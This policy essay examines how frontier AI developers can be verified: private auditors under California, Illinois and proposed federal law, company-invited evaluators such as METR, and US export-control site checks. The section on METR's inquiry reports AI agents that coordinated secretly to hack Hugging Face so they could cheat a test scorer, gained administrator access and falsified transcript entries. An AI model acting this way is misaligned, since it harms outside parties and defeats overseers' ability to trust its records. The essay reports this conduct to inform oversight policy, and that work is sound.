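A government can avoid most disputes over warrants by not sending its own inspectors. Under several American laws and bills of 2026, private firms examine AI developers, and the government approves the firms or sets conditions they must meet. A private body licensed or approved by a government for this work is called an independent verification organisation, or IVO. Because the government approves the examiner rather than each examination, no judge or official has to consider in advance what a particular visit will involve.

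### Disclosure under SB 53

These schemes build on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue a company that makes false statements about catastrophic risks.

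The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and others, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for biological-weapons skills before release. The public can read the promise and a summary of the results, but no outsider routinely checks whether the company ran the test as described. Neither California nor New York, whose RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An official who doubted the company would have to wait for an incident report or a whistleblower, or open an investigation. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a first step and predicts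 that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models.

### California approves verifiers that nobody has to hire

Two more California bills became law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets auditors apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

The final text of SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and application requirements (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law sets no date for the first designation, although *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1 January 2028 as the deadline for certifying verifiers. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of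 interest and are free of the assessed company's control. A company may pay its IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider problems such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because a verifier that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves.

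An IVO must report to the state every year on its own methods and funding, but not on the companies it has assessed. SB 813 gives it no right of access to any company, and no developer has to engage one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version under which certification by a designated private body would have given a developer immunity from civil claims for harm its model caused. Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient certificate very valuable. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

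AB 1405 imposes obligations only on auditors. From 1 January 2029, its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which would include audits of compliance with SB 53.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its certifications and a description of its procedures. The agency does not test the auditor's skill, and must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. Most of the conditions govern how audits are done. Auditors may not evaluate systems they helped to build, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the company with material responsibility for the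 subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining the company they had audited within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit. People often change jobs within this small field. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI.

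AB 1405 leaves the company and the auditor to agree on the scope of an audit. The auditor's report must state that scope, any part of it the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. If a company withheld its training records, for example, the auditor would have to report that. The auditor gives the report to the company, but the law does not require the company to publish it.

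Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Before removal, the auditor gets written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies this duty as the law's biggest departure from the California and New York models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines large frontier developers partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

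The law sets requirements for the auditor's competence and for conflict-of-interest screening, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, says the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

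The audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Since the developer writes the framework, it heavily influences the scope of its own audit. The auditor can ask for the records of a particular biological-weapons test if the developer has promised to run it before every release, but has much less to check if the developer has promised testing "where appropriate". A developer that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to promise little.

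### Audits and licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would add a second examination, with a standard other than the developer's own promises. The bill is not yet law and may change. The provisions described here are from the July 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such models is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

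Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would not need a licence, but would have to be competent and employ or contract with people who know frontier model safety. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a developer to narrow the audit by promising little.

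Auditors would be entitled to timely access to all the records, staff, systems and other information they reasonably needed. The developer could require them to read documents on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for model weights, but an auditor without notes on ordinary test records would find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputed.

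Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO to assess them continuously. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions, including those for models it uses only internally, ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

This leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a model is likely to bring benefits worth $100 billion but could cause a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. If the IVO puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so the choice of verifier could easily decide the result.

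A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their methods, their staff's qualifications and how they would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. IVOs would therefore have a reason to report every weakness they found.

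The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. It would have to describe any material limit on the IVO's access. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's findings or after a serious incident.

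The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to accept work. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence. If no applicant met the standard for independence, the duty would never start.

| Scheme | Who must be examined | What qualifies the examiner | Main question | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Designation by the state | Risks of an AI system or model | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
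| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Registration | Controls needed to comply with state law | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Competence and no conflict of interest | Compliance with the framework requirements | 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large developers | Competence and no financial interest | Compliance with the developer's framework | One year after enactment |
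| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Very large developers | Federal licence | Whether precautions are adequate | One year after the first licence |

The federal bill would also displace some state laws by barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive, since their duties fall on auditors. The bill doesn't delay the start of this ban, so Illinois could lose its audit requirement up to a year before the first federal audit is due.

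### What officials could examine or stop

The FRONTIER Act would not give officials any power to enter premises or examine compute, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for an IVO's full report and supporting materials. Developers would have to register and list their American offices, but would not have to list their data centres.

Every duty in the bill depends on whether a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and nobody has to check this independently. The 10,000-chip hall described earlier would pass that threshold in about nine and a half months at 40% utilisation. If its operator claimed to have stopped after eight months, the bill would give officials no right to read a meter or inspect the job records.

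A private verifier might get closer to inspecting a training run, because its right to examine "systems" could include a training cluster, for instance to check whether the developer protects its weights there. But only the developer has to grant access, so in the data centre shared by three firms, neither the building company nor the cloud company would have to let the verifier in.

A developer that refused access would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. A developer at the bottom of the "very large" tier has average annual revenue of about $1.7 billion, so refusing for a year could cost it more than a fifth of that revenue.

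The developer might respond that a verifier with this much legal backing is in effect a government inspector. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, but upheld the tests. If courts treated IVOs the same way, the questions about warrants would arise again. The developer could then cite *Patel* to argue that a judge should review the verifier's request before penalties start to accumulate. The bill could meet this objection by suspending the penalty while a court considers a challenge, provided the developer files it promptly.

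The Secretary of Commerce would have the stronger power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral. The Secretary's order would have to identify the model and describe the dangerous activity "with reasonable particularity", a standard much like the one for describing the target of a search warrant.

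The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary assessment, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only if there were new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

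A developer could get a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to justify the provisional order. Courts could hear constitutional claims but could not otherwise review the order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose six weeks of a training run without a judge considering whether the Secretary was right.

The bill is also vague about how the Secretary would know whether a developer had obeyed. The Under Secretary could order an extra IVO assessment of a very large developer. With a smaller one, the department would have to rely mostly on what the company reported, even though a power meter could show whether the cluster was still in use.

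### Who should choose and pay the verifier

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that private firms can hire specialists and change their methods faster than a new inspectorate could. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could adopt a better test without waiting for new regulations. The government would still need a licensing office, but not its own teams of inspectors. But even a simple register costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the California register at $5 million to $10 million a year.

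The main objection is that the developer chooses its examiner and pays it. If six companies had to hire an IVO and one IVO worked for two of them, losing either client could halve its income from this work. The IVO would know that the developer could switch to a rival, so the developer could influence it without offering a bribe or even complaining. Examiners can also depend on developers for resources other than fees. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI when it investigated the company's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Stan.

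Supporters reply that company-paid auditing already works in finance. At a California hearing on AB 1405 reported by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that businesses could not function without audited financial statements. But financial auditors have to worry about more than keeping clients. Congress created a board to inspect audit firms in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and investors can sue auditors who approve false accounts.

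The FRONTIER Act provides a version of the first safeguard by letting the Under Secretary read an IVO's full report, order a check and revoke its licence. It largely removes the second, because victims of a catastrophe caused by a model could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable argument for some protection, since few firms would accept this work if one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But with liability this limited, the main threat to an IVO is losing its licence, and an Under Secretary with only two or three IVOs would hesitate to revoke one.

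An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports more accurate. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors became much more truthful when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the random assignment contributed. Rechecking a pollution reading is also much easier than rechecking whether a company's precautions are adequate.

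Congress could apply the same idea by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs from the licensed list and pay them from a levy on developers. A developer could fairly object if its assigned verifier also worked for a close competitor or lacked the skill to handle its weights safely. A right to challenge the assignment on those grounds, like the one the EU gives providers, would address these objections without letting developers choose their own verifier. This system would cost little more than the current plan, because developers would be paying for the assessments anyway.

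Critics also doubt that the California laws will achieve much while developers can ignore them. The office of Sen. McNerney, the author of SB 813, describes the bill's scheme as voluntary. Laura Bennett, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, instead told the hearing on AB 1405 that a register was premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that poor audits would create distrust.

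The two California laws partly address the Chamber's concern, because SB 813 gives the state until 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs, a year before auditors have to register. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported the bills as complementary ways to improve safety and accountability. Illinois law may partly make up for the lack of compulsion, since it will require many of the same companies to be audited from 2028. SB 813 also requires the California agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, so developers could use some of the same work in both states.

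Even a compulsory audit by a well-chosen verifier would be a poor way to find a secret training run. The verifier depends on the developer to identify the models, offices and clusters to examine. A developer hiding a run could leave the cluster off the list, and the verifier would have no right to search for it.

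## Inquiries and evaluators that companies invite in

AI developers sometimes invite outside investigators or evaluators in, although no law requires it. The company and the outsiders agree on the terms, and nobody else has to approve them. METR examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's permission, and published an unusually full account of its terms along with its findings.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

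OpenAI had given a test of hacking skill to tens of thousands of agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined in breaking into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

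Outsiders had no obvious legal way to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a model goes on the market, but OpenAI says an unreleased research model drove most of the attack. In late July METR called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents, as The Decoder reported, and on 29 July reached an agreement with OpenAI.

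The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, and whether they hid it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. METR's answer suggests it had. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted method, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. The seventh question was fair, but the agreement did not include a matching question about how OpenAI's training had contributed.

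OpenAI helped set the inquiry's scope, which was commendably specific. It also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. Both fell outside the inquiry, as did the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the plans for preventing another.

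Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the work in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask its staff for data. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

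The original plan allowed two days, and METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. The full message board arrived late on the last day. METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, and on 3 August it asked for broader data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing records because assembling the rest would take a long time, but it invited the researchers back for 5 and 6 August.

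On that visit METR drew 100 random messages from the board to check how much it was missing. It found 15 that concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript it had. OpenAI's own larger check put the share at about 30%. After METR warned in its second draft that it might have missed important events, OpenAI collected nearly 1,200 transcripts by searching for every agent that had used the board. The researchers returned on 15 and 16 August and traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

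One miss in 100 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5%. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so about 3,000 could have come from agents METR never examined. This coverage is good enough to reconstruct the main events, but not to rule out something that only one or two agents did.

METR took no payment from OpenAI and covered its own staff costs. OpenAI supplied the free credits mentioned in the previous section, worth about $400,000, which METR spent on having the model GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records. Having people read them all was impractical. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens (word fragments), and even at one million each, one person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read all 1,300. But GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled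 it, and that the model often described the agents' conduct too charitably. An inspector with legal powers could insist on using another company's tool, provided that it ran where the records could not leak.

### What OpenAI could remove, and what METR could not confirm

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry in general, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

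OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. This gave OpenAI more influence than Brundage and colleagues recommend, since they would let a company correct only factual mistakes. METR had also accepted a review in an earlier assessment, which covered OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company released. METR removed a comparison with an unpublished draft from that assessment because OpenAI considered the draft confidential (METR, 2025).

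METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers and knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It says this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. There is no sign of dishonesty, but readers cannot tell which calls were affected. An inspector who did not need an invitation would not have to make such calls.

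METR had to rely on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted and that METR was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which it saw only one transcript. Agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but cannot rule it out. Copying the board a week earlier would have given METR less reason to worry about this, which is a good argument for requiring companies to preserve records automatically after an incident.

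OpenAI published its own account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, 26 August. It says the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR had not seen the account beforehand, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that confirming its claims was outside the inquiry's scope.

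### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack. Embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months, so they can examine a model while the company is still training it. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such a team desks, access badges and the right to publish its key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Ough suggests that the proposal may last because it could keep legislators from putting pressure on the companies.

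The details took some negotiation. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* dates the announcement to 15 October.

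Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may challenge these in public without revealing what they cover. This is a clear improvement on the OpenAI inquiry, where OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The last of these could matter for checking a training run. A common estimate of the compute used multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 10¹² parameters and 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens, this gives

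6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

just above the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. CNA says that the exclusion covers only certain architectural details. If the number of parameters is one of them, METR could not do this sum, and would have to work from chip-hours or take Anthropic's word for which side of the line a model falls on.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like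 access.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The on-site access is similar, but a bank's resident inspectors work for a regulator and the bank cannot remove them.

Anthropic's choice of evaluators has also raised doubts. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Yet the first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have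 run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they have other significant business.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, these organisations can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

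Three of the four will look directly at training. METR's two assessments, one of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and one of monitoring, focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. The fourth, Transluce, has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

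The pilot gives evaluators less access than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. In the full article, which HeadTopics reposted, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem really able to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

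That rule would discourage employees from reporting something that management preferred to keep quiet. Before the pilot began, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI answers that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the pilot, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

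OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then tell whether a finding of no deception applies only to the records Apollo was allowed to see.

A right to publish findings does not in itself give an evaluator the right to alert a government. NDTV and CNA describe METR's publication rights at Anthropic in some detail but mention no right or duty to warn officials. OpenAI's protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", a term that usually means telling the company first and waiting before telling the public. If an evaluator found that a half-trained model could help design a pathogen, or that somebody had copied its weights, publishing the details could make matters worse, while telling only the company would leave the decision to the people with the most to lose. A voluntary agreement could name an official whom the evaluator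 may contact at once. The FRONTIER Act would make such a warning compulsory for licensed verifiers.

### The White House accord and the government institutes

According to ITPro, OpenAI says its pilot supports its commitments under September's White House accord. Each company that signed agreed to an outside audit of its internal controls and to give a board committee a role in overseeing those controls. An auditor who can report to directors can turn to them when managers disagree. But directors owe their duties to the company, and the accord has no legal force, so an auditor who was refused access could not ask a court to order the company to grant it.

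The accord requires less of a company than Amodei's pledge did. An auditor could use documents and a few tests to assess whether controls work, without having a desk in the company's office or taking part in a training run. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI mentioned the accord and left out Altman's promise because it was retreating to the weaker commitment, although he hopes he is wrong.

Government institutes also test models by agreement. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the American institute's British counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with it. Access to a model before release helps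 measure what the finished model can do, but it is not access to the training run, the developer's records or the data centre.

Government testers may receive a version of a model that the public never gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested OpenAI models with the filters that block hacking requests switched off, to measure the models' underlying skill. OpenAI lists that test among several incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations, although AISI had deliberately enabled the connection to make the test realistic. Agreements for this kind of access should therefore state how the tester will contain the model and who is responsible if it attacks somebody. OpenAI says confidentiality and publication terms govern its work with outside testers.

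### What consent provides and what it lacks

Inspections that companies agree to can start quickly. METR's team was working in OpenAI's offices the same evening that the two reached agreement, and METR published four weeks later. The European Commission had legal powers but used written questions, and in late November it was still waiting for replies about that summer's incidents.

A company's invitation can also give investigators more than a warrant would, because it is hard to order people to be helpful. Under a warrant, OpenAI would have had to hand over the listed records, but its researchers would have had little reason to explain how they had compiled them. In METR's inquiry, OpenAI's researchers repeated METR's completeness check on a larger sample, let METR run its analysis up to ten times as fast, and gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions.

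The most obvious weakness of inspection by consent is that evaluators cannot compel a company to cooperate. METR got better data partly because it was free to say that its data were poor, and a report full of such warnings would have done little for OpenAI's reputation. That leverage works on a company that wants a credible report, but a company with a secret training run could accept the warnings or never invite an evaluator. When California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", it gained a litigant's ordinary right to demand documents and sworn testimony. Litigation is slow, but OpenAI cannot simply decline to take part.

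Nobody outside the negotiation approves the scope, either. An independent approver might well have asked METR and OpenAI why the inquiry stopped on 13 July although the agents continued after that date, and whether the researchers could judge the agents' behaviour without examining how training had produced it. There may have been good answers, since the researchers had only a few days and the security investigation was still under way, but OpenAI did not have to give them to anyone.

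A company can also withdraw its consent or let it lapse. Transluce's access lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and OpenAI will decide what happens after that. A contract could require the company to give notice before cutting off access, have a third party hold the evaluators' working papers, and allow the evaluators to announce that the company has shut them out. Even then, a court would be more likely to award damages for a breach than to order the company to restore access.

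A future inspectorate could treat the early removal of evaluators as a reason to inspect, by including it among the neutral criteria that American courts accept for an administrative warrant. But a company that had never invited evaluators would then run less risk of inspection. To avoid this, the law could also count the absence of evaluators as a reason to inspect, or require more frequent visits to companies without them.

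## Export-control visits to data centres abroad

American officials already inspect data centres in other countries, without a warrant or a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, sends officers to foreign companies that have bought controlled American goods. These visits, known as end-use checks, establish whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be and whether the buyer is using them as promised. BIS was already checking machine tools and aircraft parts this way long before AI chip smuggling began.

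### Who orders a visit and who can stop it

BIS orders its own checks, and no judge or other outside body reviews its reasons. An officer may visit before the bureau grants an export licence, to find out whether the buyer is genuine. An officer may also visit after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and are still there. A visit may follow a suspicious order or a tip-off, or it may be a spot check.

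American regulators' warrants have no force abroad, and under international law one state's officials may not use their powers on another's territory without its permission. The host government therefore has to agree to a visit. In practice the company must agree too, because BIS officers abroad cannot compel anyone to let them in. Their leverage is that a buyer who refuses may get no more American chips.

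Visits in China follow an understanding that the two governments reached in 2004. BIS sends each request to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visit with the company and sends an official along. The company therefore has warning, which matters more for servers than for machine tools because servers are easier to move. Chip exports to China could have severely tested this arrangement. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the chip concerned, the H200.

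BIS made roughly 1,500 checks worldwide in the year to September 2023, across every kind of controlled good. The total does not show how many concerned AI chips or data centres. BIS then had about ten export control officers posted abroad, and one officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia. Agents travelling from the United States and embassy staff made some of the checks.

### From the Unverified List to the Entity List

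Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if a host government has not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS starts to put the company to be checked on its Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions to supply the company, and before sending it goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement of how it will use them. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List, where its suppliers need licences they will probably not get.

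The threat has worked better on some governments than on others. In December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List because the ministry in Beijing had allowed the checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because the Russian government had not allowed them.

The timetable gives an uncooperative buyer at least 120 days to move the chips. One of Nvidia's GB300 racks holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, but a haulier needs far less than 120 days to move one.

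BIS can list a company that has not refused a visit. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and from the Treasury where appropriate, can add a company because it sees a risk. According to a rule in the Federal Register (2024), the committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. It does not have to warn the company first. A listed company can ask the committee to reconsider, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so the company has much weaker grounds for a lawsuit than an American business that objects to a regulator's visit.

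### Conditions attached to a sale

BIS can also get a buyer to agree to visits before there is any suspicion of wrongdoing. An export licence may require the buyer to accept checks after delivery, and a buyer who wants the chips has good reason to agree.

In October 2024 BIS applied this idea to whole sites through its Data Center Validated End User programme. An overseas data centre that passed a thorough review could receive advanced chips more easily, according to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway To Export* (2024). Operators had to accept on-site reviews by American officials. In January 2025 the Biden administration made the programme part of the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing plan. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, so the programme's present status is doubtful. BIS can still attach conditions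 to individual licences.

Many more sales have needed such a licence since November 2026, when BIS issued an interim rule covering advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. An American cloud company in Malaysia could therefore file reports instead, while a Malaysian competitor would need a licence, and BIS could make admitting inspectors a condition of that licence.

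### What inspectors found at Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and separated from it in 2023. From mid-2024 it bought about $2 billion of Nvidia equipment within a year, most of it through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. These details come from a New York Times investigation, which World Trade Scanner reposted as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).

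American officials suspected Megaspeed of acting for a Chinese company, in which case supplying it without a licence could have been illegal, and separately of sending some of the chips on to China. Megaspeed says it has complied with all the relevant laws.

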